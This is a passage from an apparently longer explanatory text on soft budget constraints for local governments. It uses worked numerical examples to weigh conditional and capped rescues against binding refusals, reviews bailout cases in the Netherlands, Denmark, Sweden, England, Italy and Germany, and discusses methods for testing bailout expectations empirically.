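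The finding about accountants is less secure than the one about intervention in general. The 52 localities had similar debts, and debt was the criterion for a recovery programme. But the ministry chose where to send accountants by other criteria, including poor tax collection and doubts about whether a council would carry out its plan. Even the debt threshold was not applied strictly, since 13 localities above it had no recovery programme in 2004 and 6 below it did.

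By this test, an accountant does not make refusal credible, because the costs of rescue and refusal stay the same. The accountant instead makes the effort on the town's behalf, whatever the council expects. This can work well while the arrangement lasts. Ben-Bassat and colleagues did not measure what councils expected, and they describe the fall in spending as only suggestive evidence that expectations changed.

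The government may have to stay in control, because a council that still expects a rescue has reason to return to its old habits when the accountant leaves. If the town fails while the accountant is there, the ministry will have approved every bill and will find it harder to refuse a rescue. Residents also lose some say over their own town. The Israel Democracy Institute's *The Political Economics of the Municipalities* weighs this loss against the improvement in administration. The best sign that a council has learned from outside control is that it can manage without it. Of the 115 localities under intervention in 2004, 55 were still under it in 2010 without a break.

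## When some rescue is better than none, and on what terms

Before a government binds itself to refuse rescues, it should check that refusing is the better policy. Refusing is better in the town example because a careful town has a crisis only one year in ten. Suppose instead that effort cuts the risk of a crisis only from 40% to 30%, perhaps because the town relies on one mine and its budget depends mostly on the price of ore.

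Effort still costs 1, but it now saves the town at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the council makes no effort even if it is certain that nobody will help. A binding refusal then costs the town and the outsiders together 6.8 a year, compared with 4.0 if the superior government pays in every crisis. The lost effort matters little here, because it would cost 1 and save exactly 1 in rescue payments.

| Risk of a crisis with effort | Does the town try if it expects refusal? | Total yearly cost of refusing | Total yearly cost of always paying |
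|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | yes | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 15% | yes | 3.55 | 4.0 |
| 19% | yes | 4.23 | 4.0 |
| 30% | no | 6.8 | 4.0 |

When a careful town's risk of crisis is 19%, the council does try to avoid one, but refusing a rescue still costs more than paying for it, because a crisis does 17 of damage without a rescue and 10 with one. The two policies cost the same when the risk is about 17.6%. A superior government that ignores the town's own loss would commit to refusing at 19%, because it expects to lose 2.28 a year by refusing and 4.0 by paying, although the country as a whole would be better off without that commitment.

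### Projects that nobody starts

Refusing bailouts can also do harm by discouraging local governments from doing some things at all. In *Bailouts in Federations*, Besfamille and Lockwood (2008) asked whether a central government would always want to commit to refusing bailouts if it could do so at no cost.

1. The central government decides whether to commit itself to refusing any further money.
2. Each of *n* regions decides whether to start a project, such as a tram line. Starting costs *c* and uses up all the region's money.
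3. A region that has started chooses its effort. Effort costs Δ (delta) and makes the project good for certain. Without effort, the project is good with probability *p* and otherwise bad.
4. A good project gives the residents a benefit of *g*, which exceeds *c*. A bad one gives nothing unless somebody spends another *c* on it, and then it gives *b*, which is more than *c* but less than *g*.
5. A central government that has not committed itself finishes every bad project, since *b* is worth more than the *c* it costs. It pays with a national tax, so the region bears only *c*/*n* of its own rescue.

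In the simplest case, a careless project always turns out bad (*p* = 0). Effort is then worthwhile for the country if Δ is no more than *g* − *b* + *c*, the benefit it adds plus the second payment it avoids. A region that expects a rescue counts only its own share of that payment, so it makes an effort only if Δ is no more than *g* − *b* + *c*/*n*, which is too low a limit. Under a hard constraint, a bad project leaves the region with nothing, so it makes an effort whenever Δ is no more than *g*, which is too high a limit.

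With ten regions, *c* = 1, *b* = 2.5 and *g* = 3, the three limits are 1.5, 0.6 and 3. The table gives the net value to the country of one region's project for four costs of effort.

| Cost of effort | Best plan | Hard constraint | Soft constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | effort, 1.5 | effort, 1.5 | effort, 1.5 |
| 0.8 | effort, 1.2 | effort, 1.2 | no effort, 0.5 |
| 1.7 | no effort, 0.5 | effort, 0.3 | no effort, 0.5 |
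| 2.2 | no effort, 0.5 | never started, 0 | no effort, 0.5 |

When effort costs 0.8, the soft constraint does the harm we would expect from the rest of the theory. The region skips the effort, and the other nine regions pay nine-tenths of the repair. When effort costs 1.7, the hard constraint makes the region spend that much to avoid a failure that would have cost the country only 1.5. When effort costs 2.2, a region under the hard constraint doesn't start the project, because it would have to spend 3.2 in all on something worth 3. A careless project, finished late with a second payment, would have been worth 2.5 and cost 2.

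A soft constraint can still be better than a hard one when there are many regions, even though each region then pays almost nothing towards its own rescue. With 100 regions, the limit under a soft constraint falls only from 0.6 to 0.51. The cases in which only a soft constraint gives the right result do not depend on the number of regions.

If regions can choose any level of effort, neither a hard nor a soft constraint leads them to choose the best one. Suppose effort is the probability that the project turns out good, and its cost is half its square. With *g* = 0.9, *b* = 0.6, *c* = 0.25 and ten regions, the best probability is 55%. The region chooses 90% under a hard constraint and about 33% under a soft one. After all costs, the project is worth 0.251 at the best level, 0.226 under the soft constraint and 0.155 under the hard one.

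### When the argument holds

The result depends on the region's care affecting how the project turns out. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the borrower knows from the start whether the project is good or poor and cannot change that. Refusing to pay twice then only deters poor projects, so a hard constraint always helps.

It also matters whether a bad project would have been worth starting. In the table it was, since 2.5 is more than the two payments of 1. If *b* is less than 2*c*, a hard constraint can lead to a worse outcome only when careless regions are sometimes lucky. If they are never lucky, a careless project always loses money, so the best outcome for the country is either effort or no project, and a hard constraint produces one or the other.

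Besfamille and Lockwood (2004), in *Are Hard Budget Constraints for Sub-National Governments Always Efficient?*, the working paper behind the article, give an example in which a project costs 1 to start and is worth 2 if it is good. Effort costs 0.8 and guarantees a good project, while a careless project is good half the time. A bad project can be repaired for another 1 and then yields 1.5. Before the starting cost, the project is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 on average without effort and 1.2 with it, so the careless plan is slightly better. A region that expects no help makes the effort anyway, because carelessness would bring it only 1. If starting costs 1.23 instead, the region drops the project, though the careless plan would have made it just worthwhile. The losses are only 0.05 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, so the effect can be real but small.

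If I were a treasurer, I would most question the assumption that the region has no money left and cannot borrow on its own. The 2004 paper notes that a region able to borrow the second *c* and repay it by taxing its own residents would finish the bad project and bear the whole cost. It would then choose the right amount of effort without a rescue. So the model is mainly a case against refusing help to regions that cannot raise money in a crisis.

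Even a region with its own taxes may be unable to use them if its workers can easily take jobs next door. In the 2004 paper, a region that has to raise 16% of its wage bill for a repair must set a tax rate of 20%, because a fifth of its workers leave. Their moving costs bring the total cost to 18% of the wage bill, so the region abandons a project worth 17%. Qian and Roland welcomed competition between regions because it stopped wasteful rescues of firms, but here it stops a repair that was worth making.

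Besfamille and Lockwood also looked for signs of the effect in Brazil, where state investment fell after the federal government tightened its rules around 2000. Investment would have fallen whether the states dropped wasteful projects or useful ones, so the fall doesn't show whether the effect occurred. Brazil has since eased the states' terms several times.

Shared taxes give another reason to tolerate a soft budget constraint. Ihori (2008), in *Overlapping Tax Revenue, Local Debt Control and Soft-Budget Constraint*, considers a local government that must share the tax revenue from its investments with the central government. If it keeps 40% of the extra revenue, it will build a road only if the road brings in at least 2.5 units of tax for every unit spent, ignoring interest. The prospect of extra grants encourages it to build more, which corrects part of the shortfall. The grants also give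 local politicians more money to waste, but Ihori finds that the gain outweighs the waste when the local share of tax is small or people put little value on national services. A larger matching grant for roads, fixed in advance, seems a more direct remedy.

### A rescue that leaves the town a loss

Most superior governments can choose something between paying everything and paying nothing. In the original town, effort cuts the risk from 40% to 10%. The superior government could pay for the rescue and still leave the town with a loss of 3.5, for instance by making it raise taxes and close its swimming pool. Effort then saves the town 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.05 on average, slightly more than the effort costs, so the council makes the effort.

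The total yearly cost is 2.35, made up of 1 for effort, 0.35 for the town's expected loss and 1 for the expected rescue. This compares with 2.7 under a binding refusal and 4.0 under an unconditional rescue.

The total depends on what happens to the 3.5. If the town contributes it, the superior government pays only 6.5 and the total falls to its minimum of 2.0. If the town instead closes a pool that cost little to run, its residents are worse off and nobody gains.

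The loss has to be between 3.33 and 5. Below that range the council stops trying, and above it the council would rather fail without help than accept the terms. In the purest version of this idea, from Besfamille and Lockwood's 2004 paper, a special tax makes the region repay the whole rescue. This restores the right effort in their model, but they note that central governments almost always set uniform taxes. One reason they suggest is that nobody may be able to verify how a project turned out.

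Bankruptcy law also limits how harsh the terms can be. The legal scholar Clayton Gillette observes that central governments usually impose harsh restrictions on local officials in return for a bailout, whereas officials whose town enters Chapter 9 keep their political authority. If bankruptcy protects the town's services so well that it loses only 3, the council will turn down any rescue under which it would lose 3.5. The harshest terms it would accept are then too mild to make it careful. A country that designs a gentle insolvency procedure separately from a strict rescue scheme may therefore make the rescue scheme ineffective.

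Terms can also be too harsh when combined. Kalamov (2012), in *Prudent Fiscal Policy in the Presence of Bailout Expectations*, finds that a well-designed penalty for deficits can stop a regional government from overborrowing even when it expects a bailout, but that adding a credible refusal to bail it out may be inefficient. The example of the town that chooses how much revenue to raise suggests why. A penalty of 0.5 per unit of deficit exactly offsets a promise to cover half, so the town raises 100, as it would with no rescue. If the superior government keeps the penalty and also refuses to pay, the town raises the full 120. It then spends 1.2 per unit to collect the last units of revenue, to avoid a deficit that would cost it 1 per unit before the penalty.

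### Imposing the terms when the time comes

A promise to attach conditions to a rescue can fail in the same way as a promise to refuse one. At step four, the superior government compares imposing the conditions with waiving them, and its earlier promise makes no difference.

Suppose that imposing terms costs the superior government 0.5 in staff, arguments and bad publicity. If the town must contribute 3.5 to its own rescue, the superior government gains a net 3 by insisting, so it will insist. If the town must instead close its pool, the superior government gains nothing by insisting and saves 0.5 by dropping the demand. The council can foresee this, so the threat to the pool will not make it careful. A paternal government that counts the town's losses as its own has trouble insisting even on the contribution, because the town's loss of 3.5 cancels its own gain.

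When the terms are mild, even slight doubt about enforcement can stop the council from trying. With a loss of 3.5, the council tries only if it is at least 95% sure that the superior government will impose the loss. Raising the loss to 4.5 lowers that threshold to 74% and adds only 0.1 to the total yearly cost, bringing it to 2.45. A minister who expects to be tempted later to waive the loss should therefore announce terms somewhat harsher than the minimum.

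Kaiser's theory distinguishes terms that the payer wants to enforce from terms that it does not. The two regions in the model tax and save too little when they expect a grant. Once the central government is paying, it wants the region to tax more because it can then pay less, so it has no reason to waive a tax rise. It could not credibly offer a fixed grant in advance in return for a fixed tax rate, because it would top up the grant of a region that fell short. Instead, it needs a law that lets it set the region's taxes or savings whenever it pays.

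If the law covers both taxes and savings, the result is the best possible, and the regions accept because they still prefer it to going without help. If it covers only taxes, the result can be worse than an unconditional rescue. The central government raises the tax rate, which gives the region more revenue than it wanted, so the region searches even less for savings.

Kaiser proves this with a formula in which residents value private spending, public services and avoiding the effort of making savings. The table gives one example, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, for a region that would have 100 units to spend if it made every possible saving.

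| | Private spending | Savings not made | Public services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 20.0 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| Rescue without restrictions | 23.5 | 58.8 | 17.6 |
| Rescue with taxes set centrally | 13.3 | 66.7 | 20.0 |

The restriction hardens the budget in that grants shrink and services improve. But it leaves residents about as badly off as if they had lost 1.3% of their resources, because the region gives up private spending and wastes much of what it could have saved. With weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, when making savings is little trouble, the same restriction brings a gain equivalent to about 3.4% of resources. It never helps once the weight on avoiding that trouble exceeds about 0.44. An overseer who controls the tax rate should therefore check the payroll too.

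Kaiser uses two cities to support the case for full control. During New York's 1975 rescue, an Emergency Financial Control Board could reject the city's budgets, wage contracts and borrowing, and the city resolved its crisis quickly. Bremen received €8.5 billion between 1994 and 2004 with almost no obligations attached, and its debt rose from €8.8 billion to €11.4 billion. The cities are in different countries and differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove the case, and Kaiser more or less concedes this by asking for proper tests.

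### A grant and a capped rescue

A higher-level government could also limit the amount of its help. In the general model Guo posted in August 2025, a province announces in advance a grant, a schedule of rescue payments based on the size of the gap, and a cap on the rescue for each level of need. Each municipality knows its own need, but the province does not. The municipality reports its need, chooses its effort and has some good or bad luck. The province then measures the gap, with some error, and pays the smallest of the scheduled amount, the cap and the measured gap.

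A cap on rescue can greatly increase local effort if it holds. The town in the earlier example needs 120 and expects the superior government to cover half its deficit. Without a cap, it raises 50 and receives 35. With a cap of 10, the town bears all of any deficit beyond 20, so it raises 100 and receives 10. But if it raised only 50 anyway, the superior government would want to pay 35, and the cap works only if that government still refuses to pay more than 10. Guo's main model assumes that it does.

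The model's rule for setting the cap uses the hazard rate, which is the density of municipalities at a given level of need divided by the share whose need is at least as great. The more the hazard rate rises, the higher the cap. A province should abolish rescues altogether, according to Guo, if

α ≥ (γω_b/ω_T) × the highest hazard rate

where α is the cost of the first unit of rescue, γ the cost of a unit of grant, and ω_b/ω_T the value that a municipality puts on a unit of rescue relative to a unit of grant.

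No province can meet this condition, because Guo also assumes that need lies within a fixed range. Near the top of the range, the share of municipalities with greater need shrinks to zero, so the hazard rate grows without limit. If need is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the rate is 2 at a need of 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Suppose γω_b/ω_T is 0.8. Under the rule, the province rescues the neediest 20% of municipalities when α is 4, and the neediest 2% when rescues are ten times as costly, with α at 40. No finite cost reduces the share to zero.

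Guo's simulation replaces the fixed range with a distribution of need that has no upper limit, but its hazard rate also keeps rising. With the parameter values chosen there, about 98% of municipalities qualify for some rescue and about 68% for the maximum. The condition could be met if the hazard rate levelled off, as it does in the exponential distribution, but that case lies outside the paper's assumptions. Guo's preprint on Newfoundland states the same condition and leaves quantifying it for later.

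Guo also assumes that rescue payments change only in steps. For example, a municipality might get nothing for a gap below 10 and 5 for a gap above it. Between steps, a slightly larger gap brings no more money, so Guo treats the marginal rescue rate as zero and assumes that the rescue does not weaken effort through that rate. This leaves out most of the problem that a soft budget constraint poses.

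The measurement error in the model brings the problem back. Suppose the province may misjudge a gap by up to 5 in either direction, with every error equally likely. A municipality with a true gap of 8 has a 30% chance that the measured gap exceeds 10, so it expects a payment of 1.5. With a true gap of 9, the chance is 40% and it expects 2. An extra unit of gap is therefore worth 0.5 to the municipality, the same as under a plain promise to pay half, so the step has not reduced the incentive to let the gap grow. The paper's argument that such effects vanish does not account for the chance of crossing the step rising with the gap.

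In Guo's model, a province that cannot commit to the schedule pays nothing for small gaps, then covers a fixed share, χ/(κ + χ), of each further unit of the gap up to the statutory maximum. Guo accepts that this weakens effort. The version without commitment is the more useful guide to a province that has rescued before, although neither version includes the harm from failures the province allows when it chooses the grants and caps.

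### Guaranteed help in the Netherlands

Under Article 12 of the Dutch Financial Relations Act, a municipality with a lasting deficit that it cannot close by itself is entitled to extra money, even if it caused the deficit. In *Soft budget constraint but no moral hazard?*, Allers and Merkus call this a puzzle, because theory warns against such guarantees, yet this one does not seem to create problems.

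Between 1998 and 2019, only 12 municipalities received such a rescue, in a country that had 355 municipalities in 2019. A typical grant was between €150 and €400 per inhabitant a year for three or four years. At €300, a town of 20,000 people would receive about €24 million over four years.

The terms probably explain much of this restraint. While the grant lasts, the council may not raise spending or cut revenue unless holding back would cause unacceptable problems and the central government approves first. A central government inspector monitors the budget, and the council has to make cuts until it balances. The money comes from the fund for all municipalities' ordinary grants, so the other municipalities knowingly pay for a failing council's rescue. In the town example, these terms amount to a rescue that is certain (*p* = 1) but still requires the council to give up something it cares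 about.

Other explanations are possible. Dutch municipalities get grants designed to let each provide similar services at a standard tax rate, so a well-run one should seldom fall short. The provinces also check budgets several years ahead and increase supervision when they see trouble. Because the guarantee covers every Dutch municipality, there is no group without it for comparison. Councils may well be somewhat less careful than they would be under a hard constraint, with supervisors intervening before the councils need Article 12.

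The scheme works better when one town fails than when many fail at once, because the other municipalities finance the fund, and it is of little use when all of them are short of money. During the pandemic, Leiden Law Blog's *a lifeline for municipalities in times of coronavirus* discussed Article 12 alongside bankruptcy and concluded that it was not the ultimate remedy.

Allers and Natris (2021), in *Preventing Local Government Defaults*, compared rules and practice in 20 European countries and concluded that a no-bailout rule is "neither necessary nor sufficient". Hungary, Portugal and Spain had such rules in law, but Hungary and Spain had still carried out many rescues. France and Austria had no such rule and no recorded municipal bailouts in at least 25 years. Counting Austria as having no bailouts is a little generous, because its states give special grants to municipalities that cannot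 balance their budgets, on condition that they make savings.

Denmark addresses the problem of ministers who waive their own terms by making intervention automatic. Its municipalities must keep their average cash balance over the past 365 days above zero, and a breach starts a procedure that puts the municipality under administration without a government decision. Thirty municipalities have gone through this since 1988, the latest in 2011, and about four-fifths of them also received grants of roughly €80 to €100 per inhabitant a year for one to three years. The rule is easier to enforce because it takes effect early, when the sums are small.

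### Cuts first, money afterwards in Sweden

Sweden's national government made discretionary payments to distressed municipalities until 1992. It later offered grants on stricter terms to 36 municipalities in financial trouble, requiring them to cut their costs and balance their budgets before they received the money. This order avoids much of the difficulty at step four, because the government can withhold the grant from a council that breaks its word instead of having to punish it after paying.

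Dietrichson and Ellegård's *Assist or desist?* (2015) examined the decade after the programme. It used the synthetic control method to compare each of the 36 municipalities with a weighted mix of others, chosen to follow its path before the programme as closely as possible. Their 2012 draft found that far more of the 36 cut their costs substantially than raised them. The revised version concludes that the conditional bailouts did not erode discipline and may have strengthened it.

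That is the best available evidence for conditional rescue, but it has a flaw that is hard to fix. The comparison municipalities also saw the government hand out the grants. If this led them to expect help and become less careful, the 36 municipalities in the programme would look disciplined by comparison even if their own behaviour had not changed. Those 36 had also just gone through cuts, and the effect of the cuts is hard to separate from that of the grant. The study is still evidence against the simple prediction that rescued municipalities return to their old habits, since these did not.

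The arrangement works only if the municipality can survive while it waits. A town that cannot pay its nurses this week cannot spend two years balancing its books first. The government could lend such a town the money at once and cancel the loan later if the town makes the cuts, but it would then be tempted again to cancel the loan even if the town had not made them.

### Permission to borrow in England

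English councils cannot go bankrupt. When a council cannot cover its spending, its finance director must issue a section 114 notice, which stops most new spending. In 2018 Northamptonshire issued the first in two decades. Ministers sent in commissioners and let the county spend the money from selling its new headquarters on everyday services, which accounting rules normally forbid. Two new councils replaced the county council in 2021.

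Ministers have since turned that kind of permission into a regular scheme called exceptional financial support, which lets a council in difficulty sell assets or borrow to pay for day-to-day costs. The government agreed such support for 30 councils for 2025–26.

The scheme usually brings the council no new money, so on paper the council still bears the whole cost. A council that borrows £50 million over 20 years at 5% pays about £4 million a year. If it borrows that much every year for five years, it owes about £20 million a year by the sixth, and it still faces whatever caused the original gap. Such a council may return for more support without being any less careful than before, so a growing list of applicants is poor evidence of a soft budget constraint. The list would also grow if social care costs were rising faster than councils' income.

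The government made the terms milder from 2025–26 by dropping the interest premium of one percentage point on loans under the scheme. On a £50 million loan, the premium came to £500,000 in the first year. One would expect a government to waive such a condition, since it hurt councils that were already in trouble and brought the Treasury very little.

Woking is a harder case. The borough, with about 100,000 residents, had borrowed around £2 billion, much of it for a town-centre development. In October 2025 the government promised in principle to repay £500 million of that debt as part of a reorganisation. Taxpayers elsewhere will fund the rescue, but the reorganisation will abolish the councillors' own council. The next few budgets of other indebted councils should give some indication of whether their leaders took more notice of the money or the abolition.

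## How to test for a soft budget constraint in data

A test for a soft budget constraint has to show that councils acted on an expectation of help, which their accounts don't record. If the councils around Woking borrow more over the next few years, that alone will not show that the government's promise of £500 million encouraged them, because social care may have become more expensive or loans cheaper.

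### Why rescued towns always look careless

Two hypothetical countries, Northland and Southland, each have 100 towns like the one in the running example. In Northland, no town expects a bailout, so all of them make an effort. Ten have a crisis in an average year, and the superior government unexpectedly bails them out. In Southland, every town is sure of a bailout, so none makes an effort. In an average year, 40 have a crisis, and the superior government bails out all of them.

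In both Northland and Southland, rescued towns have weaker finances than the rest, because a crisis is what brought the rescue. All the towns within each country behaved alike, so comparing them only picks out the unlucky ones. The comparison gives the same result whether the constraint is hard or as soft as it can be. Economists call this problem reverse causation. The analyst wants to know whether expecting a rescue leads to debt, but the data mostly reflect debt leading to a rescue.

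Softness accounts for the gap between Northland's ten crises and Southland's 40, and finding it requires comparing towns with different expectations of a bailout. Even that comparison can mislead, because Southland's towns may depend on mines or have duties that their government doesn't fully fund. According to *How Should Subnational Government Borrowing Be Regulated?* (2006), Germany's constitutional court accepted a similar argument in 1992, when it agreed with Bremen and Saarland that the constitution required most of their spending and that federal funds had not covered it. Kortelainen and Lapointe (2019), in *Inefficiencies in the Financing of Finnish County Governments*, add that central governments themselves often lack the information to tell a shock from bad management.

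A budget constraint can also be soft when no rescue takes place. *Bailing Out Expectations and Public Health Expenditure* (Bordignon and Turati, 2009) models a government that knows it would give way to a region's deficit later, and that this would cost more than a generous budget now. The government therefore provides the generous budget at the start. The region then runs no deficit, so counting rescues would not detect the soft constraint.

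### What each measure misses

Most researchers start with rescue payments, because governments publish them. The total depends on what they count as a payment. In 2007, for example, Italy's government helped the region of Lazio with about €10 billion of health debts by transferring €2.3 billion and guaranteeing another €5.8 billion. A researcher who counted only cash transfers would record little more than a quarter of that help. The total also includes rescues that no council expected.

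Tolerated arrears are harder to find. A town may owe the state payroll taxes that nobody tries to collect, and the debt stays on the books as if it were an ordinary bill. The researcher has to find out whether the tax office has stopped trying to collect, and whether it stopped out of leniency or because the town had nothing left to take. Arrears to private suppliers differ because suppliers can charge for the delay. Italian regions covered health deficits partly by paying their suppliers late, and suppliers who expected delays charged more. This credit softened the regions' budgets only if the state later settled the bills.

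The subsidy in soft credit is the difference between the interest a town pays and the interest a private lender would charge. A state loan of 100 at 2% includes a subsidy of 4 a year if a private lender would charge 6%. But many small towns borrow only from public lenders, so they have no market rate for comparison. A loan that the state intends to roll over also looks normal until it falls due.

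These channels have to be added together because, as Kornai, Maskin and Roland warned in their 2003 survey, one can tighten while another loosens. If a government cut its rescue grants from 10 to 2 while its tax office let another 8 in taxes go uncollected, an index of grants would fall by four-fifths, but the towns would be as well protected as before.

Surveys get closest to Kornai's definition, since a researcher can ask treasurers how likely a rescue is. Economists have asked managers of Mongolian firms such questions. But treasurers have reasons to distort their answers. Admitting to a 90% chance of rescue may prompt the ministry to make a rescue less likely, and a treasurer who is lobbying for money may prefer to sound desperate. A survey also records only one person's view on one day, and a researcher can't tell from it whether the council's budget would have been different if the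 treasurer had held another view.

Researchers often test for a soft budget constraint among firms by counting how many loss-makers survive. This works well enough for Hungary's state enterprises, but a town survives whatever happens to its budget. The nearest equivalent for towns is how often those in persistent deficit go through an insolvency procedure, lose their councils or impose losses on their lenders.

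Bond spreads are useful because lenders lose money if they guess wrong, but the spreads combine the risk of a crisis with the chance of a rescue. Suppose lenders lose half their money when a town defaults without help. A careless town with a 4% yearly risk of crisis and a 75% chance of rescue should then pay a spread of about 0.5 percentage points, the same as a careful town with a 1% yearly risk and no chance of rescue.

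The change in a spread as debt rises is more informative than its level. If new borrowing raises each town's risk by one percentage point, the careful town's spread rises by 0.5 points and the careless town's by only about 0.13. The comparison of Swiss cantons after the Leukerbad ruling used this idea, and the same test would help distinguish between the two possible explanations for the Chinese borrowing companies' falling interest costs. Spreads still measure only what lenders believe, and Berlin's finance minister seems to have believed something different from the city's lenders.

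### Rescues next door in Sweden

The best-known attempt to measure bailout expectations themselves uses data from Sweden. *An Empirical Approach for Evaluating Soft Budget Constraints* (Pettersson-Lidbom and Dahlberg, 2003) sets out the method with data on 286 municipalities, which received 1,697 discretionary payments from the state between 1974 and 1992.

1. Assume that councils form their expectations rationally, so that where rescues are in fact more likely, councils think them more likely.
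2. Find events that change the likelihood of a rescue in a council's eyes but have no other effect on its borrowing. The two candidates are rescues that the municipality itself received in the past and rescues of other municipalities nearby.
3. Work out how much more likely a rescue becomes after such an event, and use only that predicted part of the likelihood to explain debt.

Economists call an event of this kind an instrument. In an invented example, municipalities whose neighbours have recently been rescued have a 50% chance of rescue themselves and owe 104 on average, while the others have a 30% chance and owe 100. A rise of 20 percentage points in the chance of rescue is therefore associated with 4 more in debt. Scaled up to the difference between certain refusal and certain rescue, this gives 20 more in debt, or 20% of the second group's average.

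Pettersson-Lidbom (2010), in *Dynamic Commitment and the Soft Budget Constraint*, applied this approach to the years from 1979 to 1992, when the government made 1,408 of these payments, using neighbours' bailouts as the instrument. The paper links the test to the commitment problem, in which a supporting government ends up giving more than it was willing to give beforehand. It estimates that a municipality's debt rises by more than 20% when its constraint goes from hard to soft, an increase equal to about 3.5% of residents' total personal income.

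The most revealing check on a result like this is to see whether it holds with a different instrument. In 2003, Pettersson-Lidbom and Dahlberg's result did not. When they used a municipality's own past rescues as the instrument, the estimated effect on debt was 6% to 10%. When they used neighbours' rescues, it was about four times as large, or roughly 24% to 40%. The 2010 estimate lies between the two ranges.

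Part of that gap may be harmless. A municipality's own past rescue brought it money, which it could have used to borrow less, and this would hide some of the effect of expecting another rescue. A neighbour's rescue can raise the same expectation without bringing the municipality any money. But neighbours also face the same economic shocks. If a shipyard closes, the towns around it all lose tax revenue, the government rescues some of them, and the others borrow to get through the slump. The data would then link one town's debt to a neighbour's rescue even if no town had expected a bailout. Using only earlier rescues is a limited remedy, because the slump can continue long after the shipyard closes.

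One way to separate the two explanations is to test whether a council's debt this year is correlated with rescues its neighbours receive two or three years later. The council cannot have reacted to rescues that had not yet happened, so a strong correlation would point to shared troubles.

Swedish payments were also very common. On the 2003 count, the average municipality received about six in 19 years, or one every three years. At that rate some councils probably thought of them as ordinary income, and borrowing against ordinary income differs somewhat from gambling on a rescue. The headline figure also describes a move from certain refusal to certain rescue, which few councils can have experienced. If the effect is proportional, a council whose estimate of the chance of rescue rose from 30% to 50% would have borrowed about 4% more. In the running example the effect isn't proportional, because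 the town changes its behaviour only when *p* crosses 1/3.

I still think this is the strongest direct evidence that expected rescue raises local debt, because the method at least tries to capture the expectation and the samples contain well over a thousand rescues. The evidence for the direction of the effect is much stronger than the evidence for its size.

### Italy's health service in the 1990s

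At the start of the 1990s, Italy's regions were spending 25% more on public health care than their budgets allowed, and the central government usually covered the difference two or three years later. By 1995 the regions had almost eliminated their health deficits, although central funding had fallen in real terms and services had changed little. Bordignon and Turati wanted to know whether the regions had stopped expecting bailouts.

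Simply counting bailouts is not enough in Italy's case, because regional treasurers knew that some money would come but not how much or when. The state took eight years and five governments to cover 80% of the average regional deficit built up between 1986 and 1994. By 2002 it had left 40% of those debts uncovered in Puglia and 2% in Molise, and had given three regions more than their original deficits.

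In their model, the central government sets the region's funding, high or low, and the region then chooses its spending. As in the earlier reputation models, the region does not know whether the government is tough and would refuse to cover a deficit, or weak and would cover it.

When a region is unsure whether the government is weak or tough, a weak government can set low funding and hope the region takes it for a tough one. The model therefore predicts that when regions have more reason to think the government is tough, it will give them less in advance, and their spending will follow that advance funding more closely.

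To stand in for the regions' beliefs, Bordignon and Turati used five indicators:

- whether the year was 1997, when the European Union examined which countries could join the single currency
- Italy's government deficit relative to the European average
- whether the year fell in or after 1994, when Italy began its adjustment to the entry rules
- the size of each region's own tax base
- whether the same coalition governed the region and the country

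*Bailing Out Expectations and Health Expenditure in Italy* (2003), an earlier version of the published article, used regional data for 1990 to 1999. In the published article, spending followed advance funding more closely when regions presumably had less hope of a rescue. Regions with more tax revenue of their own spent more responsibly. Health spending began to accelerate again from 1997, once Italy had secured its place in the single currency.

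The story is persuasive partly because the pressure came from outside. Regional health deficits did not cause the Maastricht Treaty, so reverse causation is much less of a worry than in Sweden. However, the first three indicators take the same value for every region in a given year, so they also pick up anything else that affected all regions that year. For example, the central government introduced charges for medicines, and the reforms of the mid-1990s gave the regions more of their own taxes and more control over their hospitals. The added taxes and control may have helped regions cut their deficits without any change in what they expected from Rome.

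The indicators that differ between regions are more useful, though one gave a puzzling result. Regions governed by allies of the national government in Rome held spending down more than the others did, even though they might have expected gentler treatment, which would soften their budget constraints. Perhaps their leaders wanted the national government's budget to succeed. Political closeness seems a poor proxy for expected bailouts in this case.

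Past rescues were also a poor measure of expectations. They had no effect on regional spending, although they were one of the two instruments in the Swedish study. Bordignon and Turati argue that this is to be expected if expectations shifted because of the treaty and the currency crisis rather than past rescues. It also means that researchers can't reuse a measure of expectations in another country without checking that councils there pay attention to it.

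Piacenza and Turati (2010) extended the Italian work with data on 15 regions from 1993 to 2006. They split each region's health spending into the amount an efficient region would need for the same health results and the excess above it. For example, if a region spends 115 and an efficient one would need 100, the excess is 15. Expected bailouts had no significant effect on the efficient amount but a considerable effect on the excess.

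Estimated waste is closer to lost effort than total spending is, because extra money may have bought better health. But the estimate depends on how well the researchers have described an efficient region. If one region's patients are sicker in ways the data leave out, the cost of treating them will look like waste.

### Germany's votes in the upper chamber

Data from the German states offer a way around reverse causation because the constitution sets each state's votes in the Bundesrat, the upper chamber of parliament, and no state can gain votes by running up debt. Each state has between three and six votes, so small states have far more for their size. Bremen has three votes for under 700,000 people and North Rhine-Westphalia has six for about 18 million, which gives Bremen roughly 13 times as many per resident. A federal government that needs the chamber's consent has more reason to keep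 overrepresented states happy.

Fink and Stratmann (2009), in *Institutionalized Bailouts and Fiscal Policy*, used these voting weights to measure how soft each state's budget constraint was. States with more political influence had higher deficits and debts and received more bailout money.

The design addresses the objection that debt might cause influence, but votes per resident depend almost entirely on population, so its results may reflect the cost of being small. Bremen and Saarland are small, had high debts and won federal grants in court, and with so few states those two could account for a good part of the pattern. Comparing the same state before and after a change in its votes would be better. The four largest states each gained a vote in 1990, but reunification that year changed every state's finances at once.

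Voting weight may also be a poor measure of a state's incentive to borrow. In the earlier example based on Goodspeed's model of vote-seeking grants, a politically favoured region got a larger grant but had a smaller share of its extra debt covered. If German grants work that way, voting weight measures how much money a state gets, which can be a lot even if the state would gain little from another euro of debt.

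Baskaran (2011), in *Soft budget constraints and strategic interactions in subnational borrowing*, tested for a different sign of soft budget constraints in the German states between 1975 and 2005. If a state borrows because it expects others to help repay the debt, the others have reason to borrow too, before the shared funds run out. Each state's borrowing should then respond to that of the other states and the federal government. Under hard constraints, each state repays its own debt, so borrowing by others does not create this incentive. The main alternative explanation to rule out is a shared recession, which also makes all the states borrow in the same year, whether or not they expect a bailout.

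### Tax effort is a separate question

None of these studies directly measures whether local governments collect less tax when they expect help. The Swedish work measures debt, the Italian work spending, and the German work mainly deficits and debt. A town that bills its residents for 100, collects 80 and spends 100 has the same deficit as a town that bills for 100, collects all of it and spends 120. A study of deficits would not distinguish them, but a superior government would want to check tax collection in the first town and spending in the second.

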